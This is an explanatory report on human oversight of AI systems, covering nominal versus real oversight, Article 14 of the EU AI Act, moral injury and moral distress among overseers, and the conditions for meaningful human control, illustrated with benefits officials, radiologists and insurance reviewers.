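# Moral injury and loss of agency among people who oversee AI systems

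## Human oversight of AI and the worry about the people who do it

Human oversight of AI is the practice of an organisation assigning people to review, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. "Deliberate" here means that somebody has to give the job to particular people, train them and make room for the work. Hospitals, public offices and companies use many AI systems only on the condition that an overseer is there. Most research on oversight is about how well people and machines perform together. A smaller body of work is about what happens to overseers' skill, attention and conscience when they answer for decisions they can barely influence.

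In an emergency department, for example, an AI tool might analyse a head scan for bleeding, highlight suspect regions and attach a probability. A radiologist then looks at the image and confirms or rejects the finding, often quickly, because treatment cannot wait. In Gaube and colleagues' version of this example, a senior radiologist also audits diagnoses and a safety officer monitors the tool's performance for drift, so several people with different powers oversee one tool.

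In a benefits office, software calculates that a claimant no longer qualifies for a payment, and an official signs the decision before the letter goes out. The official may have access to the whole file or only to the result.

A programmer who works with an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks on its own, may do this sort of checking all day. The agent pauses before it edits a file or runs a command, and the programmer clicks to allow it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Few of them took their jobs to oversee anything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that such users have their own work to finish, and that the requests for approval make them overseers as well.

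### Approving each decision and monitoring the system

People in the field use the phrases human "in the loop" and human "on the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, and works as a gate, if no decision can be made until they act. The person is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the system goes ahead by default but they can prevent, change or override what it does. An influential older scale of automation places a computer that acts if the human approves just one step before a computer that acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. Baum and Laux think the scale misses a difference in kind between these steps, and they seem to be right, since an official who never signs a benefit cut holds it up, whereas a supervisor who never vetoes it lets it through.

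According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having a person approve each decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Monitoring is faster but depends on vigilance, which declines over time.

Programmers tend to move from approving an AI agent's actions towards monitoring them as they gain experience. According to Anthropic figures reported by Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests, and the use of full automatic approval rose from roughly 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which fits a shift from approving each action to stepping in when needed better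 than it fits neglect. The 93% approval rate does not prove inattention either, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Approving each action and reviewing overall patterns both run into trouble when the AI is an agent. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well not have the agent. If she only reviews overall patterns from time to time, she will miss a confidential detail sent to the wrong journalist. They propose that before the agent starts, she set rules, limits and conditions for referring a matter back to her, then inspect the records afterwards and revise the rules. She would then exercise her moral judgement mostly when writing the rules, at some distance from any single message or its recipient.

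### Real and nominal oversight

None of these arrangements guarantees that oversight takes place. Baum and Laux hold that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging it, is not an overseer. In ordinary usage the person is still an overseer, but the oversight is nominal because they lack the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. The radiologist's confirmation is real oversight if there is time to read the scan and a rejection would change the treatment, but it is nominal if the queue allows only a few seconds per image. The click and the log entry look the same in both cases, which is one reason an organisation can drift from real to nominal oversight without anyone deciding that it should.

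Authority also comes in degrees. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a route planner. One driver can only accept or ignore a single route. Another chooses among several. A third answers questions as the planner works, and the answers may lead it to suggest travelling on a different day or by train. Chiodo and colleagues call the first driver's position trivial monitoring, because the driver can stop the process but contributes nothing to its result. An official who can sign a calculated decision or withhold the signature, but cannot correct the calculation, is in much the same position. The power to stop a decision can still matter a great deal to the claimant. Where an overseer lacks even that power in practice, the organisation has given them what Gaube and colleagues call "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

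Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It differs from nominal oversight, which is a defect in the overseer's role. An overseer with ample time and full authority can still show automation bias, and an overseer with neither may repeatedly disagree with the machine without changing the outcome.

### What Article 14 requires

Lawmakers have several reasons for wanting a person to oversee AI systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual ones: people may judge unusual cases better than a system does, and they may consider ethics and social norms. It also repeats the point, made by critics of oversight, that organisations ironically adopt many AI systems in the hope of outperforming human experts, then appoint those experts to check the systems.

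In the European Union the central provision is Article 14 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, and those built into products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular the risks that remain after other safeguards. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must supply them in such a form that overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

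- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work. In the European Commission's text, *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

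No provider has yet had to comply with Article 14. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, names human oversight among the postponed obligations. The 2027 date applies to systems that decide eligibility for public benefits, and the 2028 date to tools that read scans, because they are medical devices. Neither date covers an ordinary coding agent, so the programmer's oversight depends on the vendor's design and the employer's habits.

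Article 14 covers what overseers can see of the system and which controls they can use, but it covers their own condition much less. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The duty to make overseers aware of it falls on the provider, although the deployer has control over workload, fatigue and working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat a printed warning as enough to meet this duty. They also quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people who work beside automation miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. That opinion explicitly recognised automation bias as a risk, but the Act's explanatory recitals do not. Sterz and colleagues count the intention to do the job properly among the conditions of effective oversight,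 but find little in the law that corresponds to it.

### From the system to the person

In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Hallsworth asks how the role affects people psychologically, a question that has been neglected. He complains that the Act contains nothing about whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the task, or for how long. His criticism is fair on motivation and endurance but too harsh on skills, since deployers have a duty to choose competent and trained people. He expects overseers to suffer exhaustion from checking too much and inattention from having too little to do, and thinks one person could experience both on the same day. As evidence of exhaustion, he cites a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers, in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. That finding does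 concern people who oversee AI, but mental fatigue is very different from moral injury.

Field evidence on overseers is thin. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the task mostly tolerable and felt free in how they did it, but they disliked the repetition and their distance from the students. They also could not tell whether their corrections made any difference, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it was used, and the team updated the assistant with it only once. A redesigned interface made the work more stimulating but left the tutors unsure whether their corrections mattered.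 The study did not concern moral injury, and findings from eight tutors in a low-stakes course cannot be extended to, for example, a benefits official. They do suggest that people can lose sight of the point of overseeing within a single term, even when nobody is mistreating them.

Mitchell and colleagues go furthest, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep their knowledge fresh. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more the machine does, the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat quick approvals as signs of success and train on them, they may end up with agents whose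 plans are easy to skim and hard to question.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they unfold. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. Much of their evidence also comes from people who use AI for their own tasks, and some of it from self-reports, so it is uncertain how well it applies to appointed overseers. Their case is also limited to attention and skill, and an overseer might keep both but stop caring what happens to the claimant.

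### The argument in five premises

Adding that moral element gives a longer argument:

1. Oversight works only if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, understands the situation, and has enough moral engagement to intervene, which means noticing what is morally at stake, feeling answerable for it and being ready to act.
2. Nominal roles weaken the sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome, and with it the sense of responsibility.
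3. People in nominal roles tend to become detached, or distressed at being unable to do what they judge right, or morally injured, with guilt, shame or anger that lasts.
4. Their skill declines too, because they no longer practise the judgements they are supposed to check.
5. Overseers who are detached, distressed, injured or out of practice catch fewer of the system's errors.

The conclusion is that nominal oversight tends to destroy what it relies on.

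Few oversight roles are nominal in every case. The benefits official may be powerless over most of the files but able to stop a wrongful cut in a few, and the argument is that the powerless cases weaken the official's readiness to act in those few. This is a reply to the objection that nominal oversight leaves nothing to destroy because the overseer could not change the outcome anyway.

Evidence for one premise does little to establish another, and some may be false while the rest are true. If distressed overseers catch as many errors as anyone else, the harm to them is still a reason to change the job, but the safety case against nominal oversight is much weaker. If the moral premises are false but the decline in skill is real, something close to Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion still holds, and regular unaided practice might be most of the remedy. Even the demand for moral engagement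 is open to doubt, because an indifferent but careful checker with a good checklist might do well at catching routine errors.

Researchers have seldom studied moral injury in people who oversee AI, so the case for it rests largely on evidence from drone crews, content moderators and clinicians, whose work only partly resembles AI oversight. The argument is also in tension with itself, because guilt seems to need a sense of responsibility, which a nominal role is supposed to weaken. An overseer who has grown detached may therefore be at less risk of moral injury than a colleague who still cares.

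## What moral injury and moral distress are

Whether an overseer who has stopped caring can still suffer a moral injury depends on what moral injury is. The two main accounts both began with American combat veterans. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who spent twenty years treating Vietnam veterans in Boston, concluded that bad leaders had often done them more psychological harm than combat had. Brett Litz and his colleagues, writing during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, gave more weight to what service members had themselves done, allowed or seen.

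### Betrayal and transgression

Shay (2014), in *Moral Injury*, sets three conditions for moral injury. Somebody must have betrayed what is right, that person must have legitimate authority, and the stakes must be high. His model case is Achilles in the *Iliad*, whose commander Agamemnon takes away his prize of honour in front of the army. Shay thinks a betrayal like this can destroy a person's trust in people generally. Someone who expects harm and humiliation from everyone may strike first, withdraw or deceive, and their ideals and attachments shrink.

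In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009) call an experience potentially morally injurious if a person perpetrates, fails to prevent, witnesses or learns about acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". They say "potentially" because the injury is the lasting damage, which many people who go through such events don't suffer. The event must severely and abruptly contradict the person's moral expectations, and the person must be aware of the contradiction, though the awareness may come only afterwards.

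How the person explains the event largely determines what happens next. A soldier who attributes it to the pressures of war on a particular day can usually still see himself as a decent person, but one who decides that it shows what he is like in every situation, permanently, feels shame. He then avoids other people, whose reactions might have corrected his view of himself. Litz and colleagues distinguish this shame from guilt, which concerns a particular act and often leads people to make amends. They offered this account as a working model and acknowledged that nobody had yet examined the separate effects of failing to prevent atrocities or of learning about them, the parts of the definition closest to an overseer's position.

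Shay says the two accounts differ in who does the violating, which is a powerholder in his account and the injured person in that of Litz and colleagues. This distinction is a little too neat, because Litz and colleagues also include acts that a person only witnesses or hears about. But their account does allow for injury without betrayal by a leader, and Shay himself gives an example. A Marine sniper at Fallujah found an enemy sniper in his sights and saw that the man had a baby strapped to his chest. The Marine fired, believing that the rules permitted the shot and that he owed it to the troops he was supporting. No leader had betrayed him, yet Shay expects him to live with the memory for the rest of his life. The two forms can also occur together, as when a Marine obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind.

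The choice of account matters for someone who only signs off decisions. Suppose the benefits official signs a cut that turns out to be wrong, and the claimant loses her home. On Litz and colleagues' account, signing may be enough to start a moral injury, because the official took part in the harm or failed to prevent it. On Shay's account, someone in authority must also have betrayed the official, such as a manager who knew the software made such errors and told staff to trust it. Hoyt, a psychologist at the US Department of Defense, points out in an article also titled *Moral Injury* (2023) that Shay's conditions may exclude betrayal by anyone without authority over the victim, such as a subordinate. Software has no legitimate authority either, so a faulty calculation would not count as a betrayal, but a manager's decision to hold the official responsible for calculations she cannot correct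 might.

The accounts also suggest different remedies. Shay says institutions can partly control his version of moral injury by ensuring that leaders are competent, ethical and properly supported. Litz and colleagues were designing a treatment, so an employer who relied only on their account could pay for the official's therapy without addressing the manager's conduct.

### Moral distress

Moral distress is the older idea, and it came from nursing. The philosopher Andrew Jameton defined it in 1984 as knowing what ought to be done when "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" to do it (quoted in Li, Shi and Tang, 2026, *Moral distress among pediatric nurses*). This definition does not require an atrocity or lasting damage, and the strain may end when the constraints are removed.

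Later writers loosened both parts of Jameton's definition. According to *A Scoping Review of Moral Stressors, Moral Distress and Moral Injury*, the nursing researcher Corley added social and procedural restrictions to the institutional ones. Fisher, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Hard then, harder now*, a study of junior doctors at a large public hospital, also count internal constraints, which could include a doctor's doubts about her own expertise. Their interviews also show why writers have loosened the requirement of knowledge. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the hospital often made junior doctors choose a single relative to sit with a dying patient. One doctor said that the policy "wasn't clearly right" but was not clearly wrong either, and was still troubled by it, a case that Jameton's definition excludes.

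The narrower definition would also leave out many overseers. An official who sees only the result of a calculation may suspect that it is wrong without knowing what the right result would be. The wider definition fits her better, but it makes moral distress harder to tell apart from the ordinary discomfort of deciding a difficult case, so researchers who use it need to explain how they distinguish the two. This report keeps the core of Jameton's definition, the strain of judging that one course is right while something prevents a person from taking it, but does not require the judgement to be certain.

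### Burnout, trauma and regret

In 2019 the physicians Wendy Dean and Simon Talbot, with Austin Dean, argued that what hospitals called burnout in clinicians was moral injury. As Hoyt recounts, people in healthcare had long attributed clinicians' distress to high caseloads, long hours, conflicting roles and productivity targets. The new name shifted attention from clinicians' stamina to the conflict between what patients need and what administrators want.

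A strong objection to the term "moral injury" is that the symptoms look like burnout. Clinicians who face that conflict every day tend to become cynical, exhausted and convinced that their work achieves little, whereas moral injury should involve overwhelming guilt, shame or anger. Unless those feelings are present, "moral injury" is a poor name for the result, though Dean and Talbot could still be right about the cause, since a conflict of values might well burn people out. Hoyt also describes a compromise, in which repeated moral distress leads to moral injury and moral injury leads to burnout. That order is plausible, but confirming it would require following the same clinicians over time, since exhaustion might equally make people less able to cope with moral conflict.

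Another objection is that most AI oversight doesn't resemble the events thought to cause moral injury. *Healthcare Workers and COVID-19-Related Moral Injury* describes potentially injurious events as rare, abnormally stressful, high-stakes situations with little time to decide. Most AI oversight is closer to meeting a monthly productivity target than to choosing who gets a ventilator. The mental fatigue that the Boston Consulting Group found among AI overseers also resembles burnout.

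Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) starts with danger. Shay describes it as keeping, in safe life, the habits that made sense when other people were trying to kill you. *Beyond PTSD to "Moral Injury"*, from the radio and online project On Being, reports that he compares PTSD to a shrapnel wound and moral injury to the infection or bleeding that kills the soldier. In the studies of veterans that Litz and colleagues reviewed, exposure to atrocities was associated with intrusive memories and avoidance, but not with the constant alertness that follows a threat to one's life. Shay disagrees about the alertness, because he has seen the body respond to a leader's betrayal as if to a physical attack.

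Moral injury and PTSD overlap in practice. Litz and colleagues cite a finding that Vietnam veterans who had killed in light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had been in heavy combat but had not killed. Smith, Peterson and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 33 specialists for *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care*. Most saw PTSD as a response to fear and associated moral injury with shame and betrayal, but one said that morally injurious events had predicted PTSD in veterans far better than frightening ones. An official at a desk is unlikely to develop PTSD from fear for her own life, but she might develop it if her job involves watching violent material.

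Ordinary regret is much more common than any of these conditions, and it is often useful. The specialists in Smith and colleagues' study distinguished moral pain, a normal signal that something has gone wrong, from moral injury, which begins when a person's response to that pain damages their relationships, their work or their ability to live by their values. For example, moral pain over a wrongful cut to a claimant's benefits can lead an official to help reverse it and read the next file more carefully, which she might not do if she felt nothing.

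### What the questionnaires measure

Some questionnaires record events and others record symptoms. The Moral Injury Events Scale, developed for the military, mostly records events. Respondents say whether, at any time since joining, they have seen morally wrong acts, acted against their own values or felt betrayed. But the scale also covers some reactions, such as being troubled by what they saw. The results depend partly on how strongly respondents must agree before a researcher counts their answer as a yes. Litz (2025), in *Moral injury: State of the Science*, attributes differences in the reported frequency of such events to differences in this threshold.

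Litz and an international group of colleagues designed the Moral Injury Outcome Scale to measure the symptoms. In *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* (2022), they noted that no standard measure existed and widened the list of events to include being the victim of other people's acts or failures, which brings their account closer to Shay's. *Association of potential morally injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms* (2025), a study of British veterans, explains how the scale works. Respondents first identify an experience that went against their moral code: something they did or failed to do, something they saw others do, or something that affected them directly. They then rate 14 statements, such as "I blame myself" and "I lost trust in others", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement), for a maximum score of 56.

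The scale's statements fall into two groups, one about shame and one about violated trust, so it can detect both the harm Litz and colleagues described in 2009 and the harm Shay described. According to *Validation of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale in acute care nurses*, researchers can add seven questions about how well the person is managing in relationships, work and daily life. These questions are useful because a score alone gives little information about impairment.

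It is not clear what counts as a high score. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (2025), a study of Swedish veterans, reports that scores of 37 or more were associated with impaired functioning in one Australian sample, and warns that the figure may differ elsewhere. The same study gives a rough guide in which 14 to 28 points is "mild". Someone who chose the middle answer to every statement would score 28, so the guide could label a person with no particular view on any statement as mildly injured. *Moral injury in animal care workers* (2026) mentions newer thresholds that compare a person's score with norms. Those may help, but norms for one occupation do not necessarily apply to benefits officials or radiologists.

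A high score shows that a person reports shame or mistrust and connects it with an event. It does not prove that the event caused those feelings or that the person was to blame. Counting events is even less informative about harm. One specialist in Smith and colleagues' study said that 30 to 50% of people report seeing or taking part in something they thought wrong, while a much smaller share have distress that impairs their lives. So if half of all AI overseers in a survey remembered approving something wrong, that would not show that half of them had a moral injury.

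Moral distress has its own scales. On the version that Li and colleagues gave to nurses, respondents rate 21 situations from 0 to 4, once for how often they occur and once for how distressing they are. Researchers multiply the two ratings for each situation and add up the results, for a total between 0 and 336. Fisher and colleagues used a similar set of 26 situations, which included taking no action on an ethical problem because somebody in authority had asked them not to, and fearing retribution for speaking up. These two situations could go into a questionnaire for overseers almost unchanged.

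Multiplying the distress and frequency ratings can understate events that are rare but severe. In the first year of the pandemic, the junior doctors in Fisher and colleagues' study rated doing nothing at the request of someone in authority as the most distressing of the 26 situations, at 3.17 out of 4. Because it seldom happened, its average combined score was only 1.00 out of 16, the third lowest on the list. An annoyance that came up constantly could easily score higher. This is a weakness when applied to AI oversight, because the order to let a bad decision through may come once a year and matter more than everything else in the job.

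### The 2025 change to the DSM

Moral injury is not a diagnosis in the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). In September 2025, however, the association expanded the manual's category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" into "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The Human Flourishing Program (2025) at Harvard, which led the proposal, says the change recognises that moral struggles deserve clinical attention without treating them as pathological. Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues (2025) write in *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* that moral problems may include moral dilemmas, moral distress and moral injury.

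The category is a "Z code", which clinicians use to record a circumstance relevant to a patient's care. The philosophical paper *Defining Moral Injury* (David Smith, 2026) points out that the code is not a diagnosis, so the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health headline *'Moral injury' officially recognized as mental health condition* is overstated. When a clinician diagnoses a benefits official with depression, the clinician can now also record that it is connected to decisions she signed.

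Specialists disagree about whether to go further. Some participants in Smith and colleagues' focus groups wanted a way to bill for the care of people who are suffering badly but do not meet the criteria for PTSD or depression. Others feared that a diagnosis would treat a healthy conscience as an illness. *Moral orienting systems* (2026) raises a related worry that the 2025 change itself may lead clinicians to treat an organisation's failures as problems inside one person. That worry applies directly to nominal oversight, where the job gives people responsibility without power, because recording a moral problem in each employee's medical notes will not change the job.

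### Has the concept grown too wide?

Researchers now find moral injury in many settings. Hoyt mentions studies of veterinarians who put down healthy animals for their owners' convenience, of teachers unhappy with district policy, and of bullying at work. *Moral Injury in Elite Sport* (2026) applies the idea to athletes. A review of more than a hundred studies found 12 definitions. The anthropologist Tine Molendijk, whom David Smith cites, warns of "concept creep" and of campaigners who use the term for their own ends. Litz, who did as much as anyone to spread the idea, wrote in his 2025 review that the science is "immature" and that enthusiasm far outweighs knowledge. Applying the term to people who approve software output stretches it further.

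Hoyt sees the case for narrowing the definition, because without clear limits researchers cannot show that moral injury differs from related concepts or that a treatment for it works. But he also sees why people resist, since the term helps some of them describe real suffering without the stigma of a psychiatric label.

In four of the six groups in Smith and colleagues' study, specialists discussed whether moral injury requires high stakes. Some, mostly from military settings, wanted to keep the term for a single event that could cause serious injury or death, but the majority did not. A researcher who interviews veterans said that only a few of their moral injuries had come from traditional combat, and another participant thought that stakes could build up slowly, "drip, drip, drip". Most of the specialists worked with veterans, so they knew the term's military use. However, they were chosen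 for their careers in moral injury, and one would expect such a group to favour a broad definition.

The best reply to the critics is to allow many kinds of cause but set a strict standard for effects. Thousands of small approvals could then cause moral injury in an official, but only if she is left with lasting guilt, shame, anger or mistrust that interferes with her life. An unpleasant afternoon with a bad file would not qualify, however strongly she felt at the time. Lasting shame is still harder to trace to three years of routine signatures than to one terrible day, and studies of overseers will have to deal with that.

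### Three officials and one error

Imagine three officials in the same benefits office. Each signs a cut that the software has calculated wrongly, and each claimant loses her home.

One official reads the file carefully, but the error is in data she cannot see. Until she learns of it, she has neither moral distress nor a moral injury. If she learns of the eviction a year later, she could still suffer a moral injury, because Litz and colleagues' definition allows awareness to come after the event. How she feels will depend on how she explains what happened. David Smith distinguishes what is objectively wrong from what a person is culpable for. By that distinction, the cut was wrong but she was not at fault. If she can accept this, she may feel sorrow and some regret without lasting shame. If she then discovers that her managers knew about the faulty data and kept quiet, Shay's three conditions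 are also met, and anger may replace any guilt she felt.

Another official finds the error and objects. Her manager overrules her, and she signs. This is moral distress as Jameton defined it, because she knew what was right and the institution made it hard to do. The manager betrayed her if they knew the cut was wrong, but may only have been mistaken if they honestly read the rules differently. Her objection gives her some protection against shame, since she can truthfully say that she tried. It protects her much less against losing trust in the office, and she may still ask herself why she signed. If these feelings fade after an appeal restores the payment, she has had only moral distress, but if they still disrupt her life two years later, moral injury is a fair description.

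The remaining official never opens the file. If the queue allows her ten seconds per case, she hardly chose not to look, and when the eviction comes to light she may reasonably blame the people who designed the job. If she had an hour and spent it on something else, the news could distress her more than it distresses her careful colleague, because she chose not to look. On Litz and colleagues' model, the danger is that she then concludes that she is a fundamentally careless person.

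She may also learn of the eviction and feel nothing. On most definitions she then has no moral injury. One of the specialists in Smith and colleagues' study would still call her impaired, because she has become stuck in moral disengagement and cannot feel pain that would be appropriate. She may well be impaired as an overseer, but "detached" is a clearer description than "morally injured", which would then cover both overwhelming guilt and its complete absence. She would score close to zero on the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, as would a colleague who cares about claimants and has come through the job unharmed, so a survey of overseers that used only this scale could not tell them apart.

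## What an overseer needs in order to have real agency

An official with ten seconds per case can hardly read the file, and time is only one of the things she needs before a decision is really hers. Sterz and colleagues group these needs under four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The amount an overseer needs depends on the job. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, but someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the fault to the provider. In 2020, the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's advisory group lacked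 causal power because, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the group could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and identify what would reduce it. Overseers don't need to know everything about the system, but they may need to know something about the people it affects, including the social norms that make one outcome worse than another.

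Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone who is drunk or severely short of sleep may lack it. Someone who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles may also lack it if the work is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander, which is a fault in the job rather than in the person's character.

An overseer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests due weight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. He meets the other three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control), so he is fully responsible for what he does, but his oversight is worse than none. They therefore hold that those three conditions suffice for moral responsibility, while effective oversight also requires fitting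 intentions.

Sterz and colleagues' definition of responsibility can also work in an overseer's favour. If she lacks power, knowledge or self-control in some part of the job, she is not morally responsible for that part, even if her name is on the letter. Her employer may be, if it had all three. However, the conditions are matters of degree, and the researchers deliberately leave open how much is "sufficient", because a factory and an admissions office need different things. That is reasonable, but it lets an employer declare that ten seconds of review is sufficient.

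The four conditions are the clearest statement of the argument's opening premise, that oversight needs power, understanding and moral engagement, but they don't match it exactly. Within moral engagement, noticing what is morally at stake falls mostly under epistemic access, and readiness to act falls under self-control and intentions. None of the conditions requires an overseer to feel answerable, so one who wants to reduce risks only because she is paid a bonus for it could meet all four.

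### Choices that change nothing

Some controls only seem to give an overseer causal power. A stop button may be disconnected, or colleagues may ignore whatever the overseer enters. An overseer may also face a pseudo-choice, in which no available option could improve the outcome. The term comes from *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a study in which participants monitored a simulated drone and could refuse every action on offer, but could not save the drone by refusing. Faas, Uth and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices so that users appear to have a say. For example, an insurer might have a reviewer choose on screen between "not medically necessary" and "insufficient documentation" as the reason for a refusal, although the claimant gets nothing either way.

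Chiodo and colleagues propose a useful test, in which a question put to an overseer is real only if different answers could lead the system to different results. Their test leaves out the power to stop the process, which should also count when judging whether a choice is real.

An unpleasant option is still a real one. An official who could have blocked a cut had a choice, even if she would have been reprimanded for it, and she may later blame herself for not blocking it. If she had only pseudo-choices, none of them could have prevented the harm, though she may not know that.

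### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is an older idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having a person in the loop is not enough for such control, because the person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. The paper proposes two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

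A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, so that its behavior would change if those reasons changed. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who wants to get home safely and in time for a football match. A car that takes sharp turns at high speed responds to the wish to be on time but not the wish to be safe. A system can also produce good results without meeting the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that successfully distinguished wolves from huskies. Inspection showed that it was detecting snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

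Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose an insurer's developers know that their software misreads handwritten forms but think the reviewers are responsible for checking. The reviewers accept that responsibility but believe the software reads handwriting well. Tracing fails because nobody has both kinds of understanding.

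Appointing someone to take responsibility does not fix this. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski argues that calling the safety driver responsible would not satisfy tracing unless the driver had the right training and a practical chance to act. Chiodo and colleagues report that the car first warned the driver of the collision 0.2 seconds before impact.

Sterz and colleagues judge a person, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judge the whole arrangement of people and machines. A system may track the reasons of lawmakers or designers, and the person with the necessary understanding may be someone other than the official who signs the letters, such as an engineer. The official could then have no agency even though the system is under meaningful human control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explicitly bases control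 mainly on how well a system's behaviour follows human reasons, rather than on a person's causal power over it.

Tracing adds something that the four conditions leave out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that if commanders do not feel that a weapon's actions are their own, the weapon may be outside meaningful control, however strict the commanders' legal duties are. They want people in the chain who are "capable and motivated" to prevent harm, which comes close to moral engagement. But they accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both tracking and tracing, whereas the requirement of fitting intentions rules that commander out.

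Neither account has become the standard. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found frequent mentions of tracing and tracking but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. Kozlovski also objects that the relevant reasons sometimes don't favour a single action, so it is unclear what a system should do to track them. A person with time to think may be most useful in those cases.

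### A reviewer with half a minute per file

Imagine a claims reviewer at a health insurer. Software recommends paying or refusing each claim, and she must confirm or reject the recommendation. She has half a minute per file and cannot see the inputs the model used. Her manager questions her every time she rejects a recommendation.

She most obviously lacks epistemic access, since she cannot tell whether the model relied on an outdated diagnosis or another patient's record. The EU's oversight rules might not help her. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. To fix this, the insurer would have to show her the inputs and give her time to read them. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also lists plain-language reasons for each decision and a score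 for the system's confidence.

The insurer may also have a legal reason to do this. Chiodo and colleagues explain that in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice treated a lender's heavy reliance on an agency's credit score as a solely automated decision. EU data protection law generally forbids such decisions when they seriously affect people. A reviewer who can see little more than a recommendation might not count as human involvement either.

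Her causal power depends on what happens after she clicks "reject". If a colleague reassesses the claim, she has some. If the claim goes back to the same model with the same data, she has a pseudo-choice. If each rejection requires a five-minute form, it takes the time she needs for ten other files, so she can make only a few rejections a day. The insurer would need to send rejected files to a person and count the extra work towards her quota. The EDPS also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which would let her halt the whole system when she suspected a repeated error, without fear of reprisal.

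Her self-control is also doubtful, because hardly anyone could read 960 files a day attentively. The remedies, all on the EDPS's list, are a limit on files per shift, rotation between tasks, and breaks after demanding decisions.

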